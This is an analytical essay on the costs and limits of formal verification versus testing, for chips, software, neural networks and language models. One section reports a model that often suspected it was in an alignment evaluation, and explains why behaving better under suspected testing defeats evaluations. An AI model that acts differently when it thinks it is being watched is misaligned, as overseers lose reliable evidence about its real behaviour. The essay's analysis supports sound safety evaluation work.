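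Leanstral was less reliable when it also had to work out what a program should do. Mistral ran it on 57 code repositories, where it guessed the programmers' intentions, turned them into properties and tried to prove each one. If four attempts failed, it tried to prove the property false. This process flagged 47 properties as violated, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, including five that were previously unreported. Somebody had to examine the other 36 and dismiss them. One of the bugs appeared only when the input was the largest possible 64-bit number. Mistral thinks testing would typically miss such a case, although careful testers do try extreme values.

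*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports on agents that choose what to verify, write the specifications and prove them, all with almost no human labour. They produced more than 1,200 theorems about three real programs and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because that number can include many minor results. Lean accepted all 403 theorems that Lyu and colleagues' system produced about six small circuits, but only 45 stated high-level properties. The other 358 were supporting facts, for example that updating one register leaves another unchanged.

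### Proofs and assertions for hardware

CircuitProver gives an agent a circuit and a plain-English description of it. The agent turns the description into formal properties and proves them for every permitted input width at once. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system proved all 63 test circuits, taking about eight minutes each on average. It proved 47 with Sonnet 4.6 and 31 with Haiku 4.5.

The system also verified multipliers and dividers from two open-source processors, Rocket and XiangShan, in 4 to 49 minutes each. However, these circuits are small. The longest has 377 lines of code, while the IBM floating-point unit described earlier had 15,000. The team also simulated small versions of the circuits on every possible input to check that the formal properties matched the intended behaviour, so the specifications still relied on testing.

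Chip engineers more often write assertions, short properties that a tool checks against the design. Language models can produce these quickly from a design document, but *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists several common faults, including wrong signal names, repetition, gaps in coverage and vacuous proofs. For the multiplier that finishes within eight cycles, a model might write an assertion that the result is correct if the valid signal first rises nine cycles after start. The proof would be vacuous because the signal never rises that late, so the assertion would hold even if every product were wrong.

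*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) describes a tool that inserts faults into the design and rejects any assertion that still passes on the faulty versions. This catches assertions that are too weak, but not ones that specify the wrong behaviour. Wrong assertions are a greater risk when a model writes them by reading the RTL, as some of the tools that Zheng and colleagues review do, because the model may copy the designer's mistake into the specification. A mistake shared by the design and the specification hid an error on the Core i7.

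### Which part of the cost falls?

The effort needed to write the proof has fallen the most. If AI cut the 11 person-years of proof work for seL4 by 95% and left the seven person-months of specification unchanged, the total would fall from about 11.6 person-years to 1.1, and the specification's share would rise from 5% to about half. Eliminating the remaining proof work could then save only the other half. AI can draft specifications as well, but the 36 false alarms from Leanstral show that somebody has to check the drafts.

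Maintenance used to take a lot of work. On seL4, a small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and Donaldson reports that one new feature took about a person-year. He cites a 1979 critique in which DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that constant change in programs "sounds the death knell for verification". At Amazon, small and apparently unrelated edits have broken automatic proofs and delayed releases of one product.

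AI should be good at repairing proofs, because the checker shows which steps failed and the theorem often stays the same. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean, which would be a huge task by hand. In CircuitProver, reusing lemmas and proof plans from earlier circuits cut the total time for the four processor circuits by 57%. Few figures exist yet for proofs that a team has kept up to date through years of changes. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, suggests that hardware teams track how much of their earlier evidence each change invalidates. Changing the specification will probably remain expensive, because people have to decide again what they want.

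Review takes less effort if people read the specification instead of the code. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) estimates that this could save more than 90% of reviewers' attention, and proposes measuring the saving by comparing the length of the specification with that of the code and proof together. That comparison exaggerates the saving because it includes the proof, which reviewers of an unproven system would not have read. He et al. report that the seL4 kernel has about 3,000 lines of abstract specification, 10,000 lines of C and more than 100,000 lines of proof, so the specification is less than 3% as long as the code and proof together. Compared with the C alone, reading the specification would save at most 70% of reviewers' attention, and less if formal specifications are slower to read than C.

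Reviewers also have to check which parts of a program have no theorems. A post on kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs that decompressing a file restores the original. A 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes could crash the program by making it request more memory than the computer had. The code that reads the listed size had no theorems. In the decision rule, cheap proofs help with such an error only if someone uses them to widen the scope share s.

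### Measuring the verification burden

Verification burden is a proposed measure of how much proof adds to the cost of a program:

verification burden = cost of the proof / cost of writing the program with ordinary checks

For seL4, the burden was 20.5 / 2.2, or about 9. Excluding the reusable tools, it was about 5, and for the second kernel that Klein et al. imagined, it would be less than 3. Anyone who quotes a burden should therefore say whether it includes tools, and whether the work is done once or repeated with every change.

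With AI, researchers can use tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, to compare the effort of writing a program with the effort of proving it correct. They would ask the same model to write a program that passes its tests and then to prove it correct, and count the tokens for each step. Using one model avoids the differences in skill that make person-years hard to compare. Researchers would need more than an average, because difficulty varies so much. CircuitProver needed about 98,000 tokens for a typical arithmetic circuit and 10,000 for those in its miscellaneous group. These figures don't show how the effort of proving compares with the effort of writing, because people had already written the circuits.

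Proof can be a good investment even when the burden is high, because the decision rule depends on the cost of the proof, not on its ratio to the cost of writing the program. Suppose a program costs $1,000 to write and $5,000 to prove, a burden of 5. If AI cuts these costs to $10 and $200, the burden rises to 20, although the proof is 25 times cheaper.

### Cheaper tests and cheaper attacks

AI has also made other ways of finding errors cheaper. In the 2026 chip survey by Siemens EDA, 82.8% of participants used AI in verification beyond trial projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their work. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% overstates the use of language models. The leading uses were debugging, generating tests and analysing coverage, which all mainly support simulation. Participants named poor integration with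 existing tools, lack of good data and lack of trust as the main obstacles, ahead of cost. Kleppmann's forecast was about software, but chip engineers already use proofs more than most programmers do, and even they seem to apply AI mostly to other tasks.

Better tests leave fewer errors for a proof to catch. In the invented example, a $6m proof brought a benefit of $8.5m. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the proof to $2m, while AI-written tests cut the chances of a recall and a respin by three-quarters. The benefit falls to about $2.1m, so the proof is barely worth buying even at the lower price. At $3m, it would not be worth buying. The better tests may also leave mainly rare errors, which a proof is good at finding, so the company would need to estimate s and d again.

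Attackers can use the same tools. Leanstral is free to download, and anyone could run it on public code to look for exploitable bugs. An attacker who knows the right input can reliably trigger an error so rare that customers may never encounter it. If the 2% chance of a recall in the example came from a security hole, and AI-assisted attackers raised it to 6%, the benefit of preventing recalls would rise from $7m to $21m.

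AI could reduce the loss L by helping a software company find and repair a security flaw within hours, leaving attackers less time to do damage. It could also increase L by helping attackers strike many customers before a repair is ready.

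## What can proof and testing each show about a neural network?

A neural network is harder to specify than a divider circuit because engineers train it on examples instead of writing rules for it. No formula defines which images show a pedestrian, for example. Engineers can state narrower properties of a network, prove some of them, and test the rest of its behaviour.

A network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. A common choice is ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights and similar constants are the network's parameters, and their number is the usual measure of its size.

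### A property that engineers can prove

Most research concerns local robustness, which means that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. Suppose a network correctly labels an image x as a stop sign. It is robust within a distance ε if:

for every x′ in which each colour value differs from x by at most ε, score(stop sign) > score(any other label)

If ε is 2/255, each colour value may move by up to two of its 255 steps, which a person would hardly notice. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 such values, and each can take up to five settings, so about 10^2147 altered images meet the condition. One proof covers all of these images, which are too many to test, but it does not cover a different photograph of the same sign.

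Some networks have specifications closer to those of ordinary engineering. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that plans the output of power stations. Its property limits how far the plan may exceed the capacity of the generators and lines. Another network estimates how long an aircraft part will last, and its estimate must stay within an expected range for given sensor readings.

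### Propagating bounds and splitting cases

Computing the exact range of a network's outputs is slow, so tools begin with bounds that are certain to contain it. The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of each unit from layer to layer. A small example shows how it works and where it fails:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

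Each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the method gives bounds of 0 and 2 for y. These bounds do not prove a specification that y is at most 1.5. The specification does hold, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The bounds are loose because they include the case where both units output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves it. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit gives 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so the property holds.

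Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain a method called CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels because CROWN tracks how each unit depends on the original input. In deep networks, the gaps between its bounding lines and the true function add up, so tools still have to split the problem into cases.

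A ReLU unit is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative. Once a tool fixes the state of every undecided unit, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to bound. But k undecided units have 2^k combinations of states. Ten units give 1,024 cases, and 50 give about 10^15.

This is the worst case. The example had two undecided units, but one split decided both, so it needed two cases instead of four. Tools rely on such shortcuts and on bounds that settle many cases together. No known method is fast for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a method that always solved it quickly could also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast solution.

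### How large a network can tools verify?

The annual competition VNN-COMP provides the best comparison of tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark counted as regular if at least half of the participants had voted for it. Each benchmark is a set of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours.

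A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proved the property or found a counterexample. It earned nothing if it ran out of time and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if more than about 94% of its guesses were right.

The 2026 competition kept this scoring and had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These are its results on five of the benchmarks:

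| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

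A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network, VGGNet-16, but left more than a third of the instances unsolved for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's creators had removed the instances that a simple method could prove. Because results depend on which instances are included, 94% is not an estimate of how often a company would succeed with its own network.

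Verifying small networks has become much faster. The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. A quarter of the properties turned out to be false.

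Many of the properties cover very small changes. In one benchmark, a network must still recognise the object in front of a robot's camera after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. In ordinary use, the camera moves much further than that. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances.

### How far to trust a "proved" result

Verification tools contain bugs too. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and 58 from nnenum. The winner had one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner.

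The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample to see which is right. If no tool finds a counterexample, an incorrect claim of proof goes unnoticed. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties were true, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, could prove only 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 answers may all be correct, but nobody had an independent way to check the 77 that α,β-CROWN did not resolve.

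A proof assistant such as Lean avoids this problem because it checks every step of a proof. Some researchers are building neural-network verifiers that also produce checkable proofs, and Ladner and colleagues hope to require such proofs eventually. Until then, a company that relies on a verifier has to trust a large program, so running two verifiers built by different teams would be prudent.

Rounding may also prevent a proof from holding for the network in use. Many verification tools treat arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds the result of each operation. If the scores for two labels are almost equal, rounding can change which one is higher. The 2026 organisers had to specify the exact software version for running networks so that such borderline cases would give the same result each time.

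### Networks that control machines

A car maker cares more about whether the car crashes than about the network's output. To prove that the car will not crash, a tool has to analyze the network and the car together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for this kind of proof, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks.

In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another, both travel at 30 to 32 metres per second, and the car in front suddenly brakes. The network must keep a safe distance for five seconds:

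distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed

The network chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second, so the tool must track 50 decisions. At each one, it takes the set of all positions and speeds the cars could have reached, bounds the network's output over that set, and uses the equations of motion to compute the next set. Any overestimate at one step enlarges the set at the next. If the sets grow too large, the tool cannot rule out a crash even when none is possible.

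This theorem is more useful than local robustness because it concerns the distance between the cars, but it also needs more assumptions. The benchmark fixes how hard the front car brakes and how much air resistance slows both cars, and it gives the network exact measurements of speed and distance. A real car estimates those measurements from cameras or radar, often with a much larger network.

The controllers are tiny. The one for the car has fewer than 2,000 parameters. A benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance uses nine networks, each with five layers of 20 units, and the previous advice to the pilot determines which network is used. Another controller has a single layer of 500 units and must steer a vehicle to a target within ten seconds, from starting positions that differ by only 0.05 in each direction.

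### The distance to language models

Moonshot's Kimi K2, a language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. At the precision that verification tools commonly use, its parameters alone would take up about 4,000 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than 80 of the 48-gigabyte processors that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used in their experiments. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found ways to spread the work over two processors. One method cut peak memory by 34–39% and left the bounds unchanged. Another halved peak memory but loosened the bounds for one six-layer network by hundreds of units.

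The main problem is that bounds get looser with each layer and the number of cases can double with each undecided unit. More memory would not solve this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how far researchers have got with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Each check it describes tests whether a tiny change around one input could alter the model's next token.

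For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 inputs using a safety factor of 2, which the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, they found no errors in 450 checks on 150 separate inputs to GPT-2 and a smaller model. The guarantee therefore depends partly on testing, and by the zero-failure rule, 150 successes are consistent with an error rate of up to 2%.

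Each token in a GPT-2 answer comes from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Even if a tool could verify one token for one prompt, people would still need a precise definition of a harmful answer.

Engineers can instead verify small networks that work alongside a language model, such as the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP. The language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters uses them to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The property to verify is that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

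α,β-CROWN found a point where the answer was wrong in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these points may not correspond to any real sentence, so a user might be unable to cause those failures. A proof for a box does not cover a new rewording that falls outside it.

### Networks built to be provable

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify. At each training step, they compute the network's output for the original image and bounds on its outputs for slightly altered versions, then adjust the weights to improve both. This makes the bounds tighter but the network somewhat less accurate.

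Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained in this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool also proves local robustness. These are the results for the narrower of two network designs:

| Images | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
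| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary training can exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the network for ε = 2/255 makes at least three times as many mistakes on unaltered images, and the one for 8/255 makes more than eight times as many. A company would accept this only if deliberate small changes to its images were a serious threat. For most products, the extra mistakes would do more harm than the attacks.

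Training also takes more computation. An interval has two ends, so bounding a layer takes roughly twice as much work as computing its ordinary output, and a training step that does both takes about three times as much. Verification requires additional computing time. Of 60,000 attempts on the six networks, 2,994 ended without an answer after 1,000 seconds each. Those failures alone took 832 hours of computing, which costs about $2,100 at $2.50 an hour.

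The unanswered cases also make the networks hard to compare. For ε = 2/255, the wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3% and the narrower one 66.0%, but the tool ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's images and 6.6% of the narrower network's. If every unanswered property were true, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but the tool was too slow to determine whether it is.

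Certified accuracy is a result of testing. Each proof covers one of 10,000 test images, and the 66.0% figure is an estimate of how often a proof would succeed for a new image of the same kind, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. If customers' images differ from the test images, the figure no longer applies.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Weaker guarantees are available for networks of any size, because they only require running the network. Two of the tools in VNN-COMP, NNV and n2v, include a method called conformal prediction. Suppose a tool picks 999 random altered versions of an image and records how close each comes to changing the label. The next random version is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so the chance that it comes closer than every earlier one is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any network, but only for changes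 picked at random in the same way, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst change.

Randomised smoothing does protect against an attacker. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each one and takes the most common label. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive that label, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

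radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to p on a bell curve. If p is 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so a σ of 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.58. The radius measures the combined change to all the pixels, and a change of 1 would take a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum.

The user can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The network also has to run once on each copy, so with 1,000 copies, each decision takes 1,000 times as much computing. A company pays for this extra computing for as long as the product is in use.

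### What road testing can show

Driverless cars are the most favorable case for testing, because companies have run them for so long in real traffic. Even so, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover the 275 million fatality-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles almost reach that total. Without any deaths, they would give an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, practically the same as the human rate of 1.09. But if testers count the motorcyclist's death in 2025 as a failure, they need the highest expected number of deaths, m, that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no more than one:

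e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.74, so the bound rises to 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars would have to drive about 435 million miles with only one death to bring the bound back down to the human rate.

The evidence on less serious crashes is much stronger. Kalra and Paddock put the American injury rate at 77 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would injure about 209 people over Waymo's distance. Chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 30. If Waymo's cars caused injuries 68% less often, the reduction Jacobs reported for crashes, the difference would be far larger than that. Fewer injuries probably also mean fewer deaths, but the ratio of deaths to injuries may be different for driverless cars, which eliminate drunk driving but may misidentify unusual objects.

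This record covers the whole car, including its sensors, maps and backup systems, so it does not show how reliable any one network is. Waymo also changed its software during those miles, and its cars have driven on a different mix of roads from human drivers.

### Simulated scenarios and searches for failures

Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare danger as often as they like. Suppose, for illustration, that a child runs into the road in front of a car once in 10 million miles. If a simulated car avoids the child in all of 10,000 varied runs, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its chance of failing. Multiplying this bound by the frequency of the event gives at most three such accidents in 100 billion miles. Establishing the same bound by road testing would take about 100 billion miles without such an accident.

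The saving is very large, but it applies to only one scenario. The engineers have to know how often that scenario occurs, and the simulated child has to look and move enough like a real one. The total leaves out any situation that nobody has listed, as coverage lists for chips do.

Engineers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. For a neural network, they can use projected gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each input value would affect the output, moves the input in the most harmful direction and repeats. In VNN-COMP 2026, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple used this method to find 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner found.

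Such a search can be much more effective than sampling. On the sentence classifiers, SuperSimple found all 662 known counterexamples, while SobolBox found 203. SobolBox spreads sample points evenly over the permitted inputs and then searches around the most promising ones. A company that tested only with samples might have concluded that most of these properties were true.

But failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. One benchmark contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from gradient searches. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. This result shows that gradient searches can miss failures, but not how often they do so in real networks, which are not usually built to defeat a search.

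### Estimating rare answers from language models

A language model usually picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study the probability p that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. If n sampled answers are all harmless, a stricter version of the zero-failure rule gives 99% confidence that p is below about 5.3/n, or about 0.5% for a thousand answers. The bound depends on the settings as well as the prompt. In one example, the researchers found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often.

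They also found a way to calculate a lower bound on p that is certain to be correct. The model assigns a probability to every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 10%, 2% and 50%. The model will give that answer 0.1% of the time. If the answer is harmful, p must be at least 0.1%, whatever other answers the model could give. Each further harmful answer adds its own probability to the bound.

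To find harmful answers quickly, the method identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies them, and steers the search towards it. Even if the pattern misleads the search, the resulting lower bound is still valid, though low, as long as the classifier that labels answers as harmful is correct. The method works on current language models, but a lower bound can only show that a model is dangerous, not that it is safe. A high bound could justify holding back a release, while a low one might just mean that the search was poor.

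Other methods give estimates without guarantees. Angell and colleagues, whose work Nazeri and colleagues describe, sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and then correct for the difference. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the normal model would give it once in a million. Each appearance then counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. The unsafe version will produce the answer about ten times in a thousand samples, while the normal model would need about ten million samples to do so. The estimate will be too low if the normal model has harmful answers that the unsafe version almost never gives.

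### What weakens testing for AI

Tests predict failures only if later inputs resemble those in the tests, and even small differences can matter a lot. One network in VNN-COMP read German traffic signs with 96.5% accuracy but Chinese signs of the same types with only 81.5%, so its error rate was about five times as high. A proof can cover some changes of this kind if engineers can describe them. In another benchmark, a second network slants handwritten digits, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the digit classifier still read them correctly in 64 of 72 instances. These proofs cover only the slants that the second network can produce.

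Adversaries choose inputs that cause failures, so a network's average failure rate is a poor measure of how well it withstands them. The network that read German traffic signs so accurately was one of three in a VNN-COMP benchmark on small changes to images of signs. The verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the benchmark's 45 instances and proved none robust.

Frequent updates make test results go out of date. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an updated car may need millions more test miles. A proof about a network also stops applying when the network's weights change, but a tool can rerun the verification against the same specification. All 186 ACAS Xu instances fit within the competition's six-hour limit.

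Language models can recognise tests, which is the newest difficulty with testing them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results do not predict how it will behave in real use.

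Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, which would normally give an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. If it suspected it was being tested in 96% of them, only the other 120 show how it behaves without that suspicion. The upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions is 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times higher. This bound is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and it may suspect one just as often with real users. Testers could compare its behaviour with and without signs of suspicion, but with only 120 cases without them, they would detect only a large difference.

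A proof would avoid this problem, because it covers every permitted input, whether or not the input looks like a test. No such proof exists for the behaviour of a large language model.

### What a unit of assurance costs

The cost of assurance differs greatly between a small controller and a language model. The comparison below assumes that a computer costs $2.50 an hour and performs a trillion operations a second on a small network, and that generating and judging one language model answer costs one cent. The ACAS Xu proof figure assumes that the tool uses the full six hours.

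| Evidence | ACAS Xu network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of one property | 8 cents | No method available |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 cent | $30 |
| Failure rate below 1 in a million | Under 1 cent | $30,000 |
| Failure rate below 1 in a billion | About 5 cents | $30 million |

The last three rows use the zero-failure rule, so they assume that no test fails and that the tests resemble real use. For a language model, the cost of testing rises quickly as the limit on the failure rate gets smaller, and even a very small limit may not be enough. A service that answers a billion requests a day with a failure rate of one in a million would give 1,000 harmful answers daily. Smarter sampling might cut the cost to a tenth, but the company has to repeat the tests after each major update.

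For the small network, computing costs almost nothing for either proof or testing, so the extra cost ΔC is mainly for the time people spend deciding what to prove. If this takes one engineer a month, it costs $25,000 at the salary assumed earlier. If the proof would prevent half of the errors that could cause a $500m recall, it pays for itself when the chance of such a recall is above 0.01%.

An image classifier needs a different estimate, because local robustness covers few of the ways a classifier can fail. It doesn't cover fog, unusual objects or wrong labels in the training data. If the proof would prevent only 1% of the relevant errors, the same $25,000 is worth spending only if the chance of a recall is above 0.5%. This threshold doesn't account for the accuracy lost in making the network provable.

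A company that uses a large language model can often benefit more from verifying the ordinary software around the model than from verifying the model itself. For example, a program that decides which files the model may open has a short specification, and proving that the program meets it takes the same amount of work whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion. The proof remains valid when the company replaces the model, as long as every file request still has to pass through that program.

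## Which harms from AI can a specification describe?

A program that decides which files a language model may open has a short specification, but nobody has written a complete specification for the advice the model gives. The decision rule represents this difference with the scope share s, the fraction of escaped errors that the specification covers.

For a divider circuit, s is high because arithmetic has an agreed standard. IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point numbers, even defines how to round a quotient with too many digits, so the core of the specification fits on one line:

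for every permitted a and b, result = round(a / b)

The inputs and output alone are not enough to judge a chatbot's answer, because whether it is harmful can also depend on the user. "Take ibuprofen" is reasonable advice for most people with a headache, but it can harm someone with a stomach ulcer.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A robust specification would need a very detailed model of the world, because the effect of advice depends on so many facts about the world. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they have no reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. "Does not mislead" is no easier to specify, since even a genuine photograph can mislead when posted with the wrong date.

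*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as harm must be incomplete. An incomplete specification can still be useful, but a proof is worth less as s falls. Suppose a $6m proof exposes 90% of the errors in its scope, and the component has a 2% chance of causing a serious loss. The proof breaks even if that loss would be about $350m when s is 95%, or about $17bn when s is 2%.

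Engineers can nominally raise s by specifying a substitute for harm, such as a list of forbidden phrases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute can match human judgement in ordinary use but fail once a system is optimised to satisfy it. A chatbot trained to avoid the listed phrases might learn to give the same dangerous instructions in other words, and the proof would still succeed.

### The case for broad guarantees

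The most ambitious proposals would use proof to control AI systems that are more capable than people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only proof can guarantee control, because even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. Tests can miss a flaw that a capable adversary may find.

One proposal is hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that the program obeys certain rules. People would only need to understand the rules and trust the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of code.

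Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, manufacture it and spread it with drones. They want a guarantee at every stage. Design software would produce only molecules proved safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. The group would have to defeat all of these barriers.

Tegmark and Omohundro also infer from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. The inference is sound for a mathematical model of a finite machine, but the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to discover, so a system without a known proof may still be safe.

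Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed a more general framework with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

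For a driverless car, the world model would describe how other vehicles and pedestrians can move, and the specification would forbid collisions. The verifier would check the car's behaviour against every movement the model allows. Engineers can state the requirement to avoid collisions even though they cannot define which images show a pedestrian.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect reuse to lower the cost, as it did for chip proofs, because a company could check many AI systems against the same specification.

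### Does the difficulty move into the world model?

A proof is about symbols, so its conclusion applies to a real car only as far as the equations describe that car and the road. Makers of driverless cars already use formal methods on parts of their systems, but they do not sell cars proven never to crash.

Biology is much harder to model than traffic. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier would need to predict its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for random testing, says that proving DNA safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

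Even a perfect theory would need data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the state of human cells. Such data are hard to collect. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would take more than a million petabytes.

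Hatfield-Dodds concludes that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much work that leaves. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least:

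(1 − ε)^n

For a controller that makes one decision a second, or 86,400 a day, and a model with an ε of one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 92% chance of a safe day. The true chance may be higher, because many errors in the model would do no harm.

To guarantee 99.9%, ε must be about one in 86 million. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 260 million seconds, or 3,000 days, of observation without an error in the model. But 3,000 days without an accident would support the same 99.9% figure without a proof. The proof reduces the testing needed only if engineers have other good reasons to trust the model, or if they can use one well-tested model to verify many systems.

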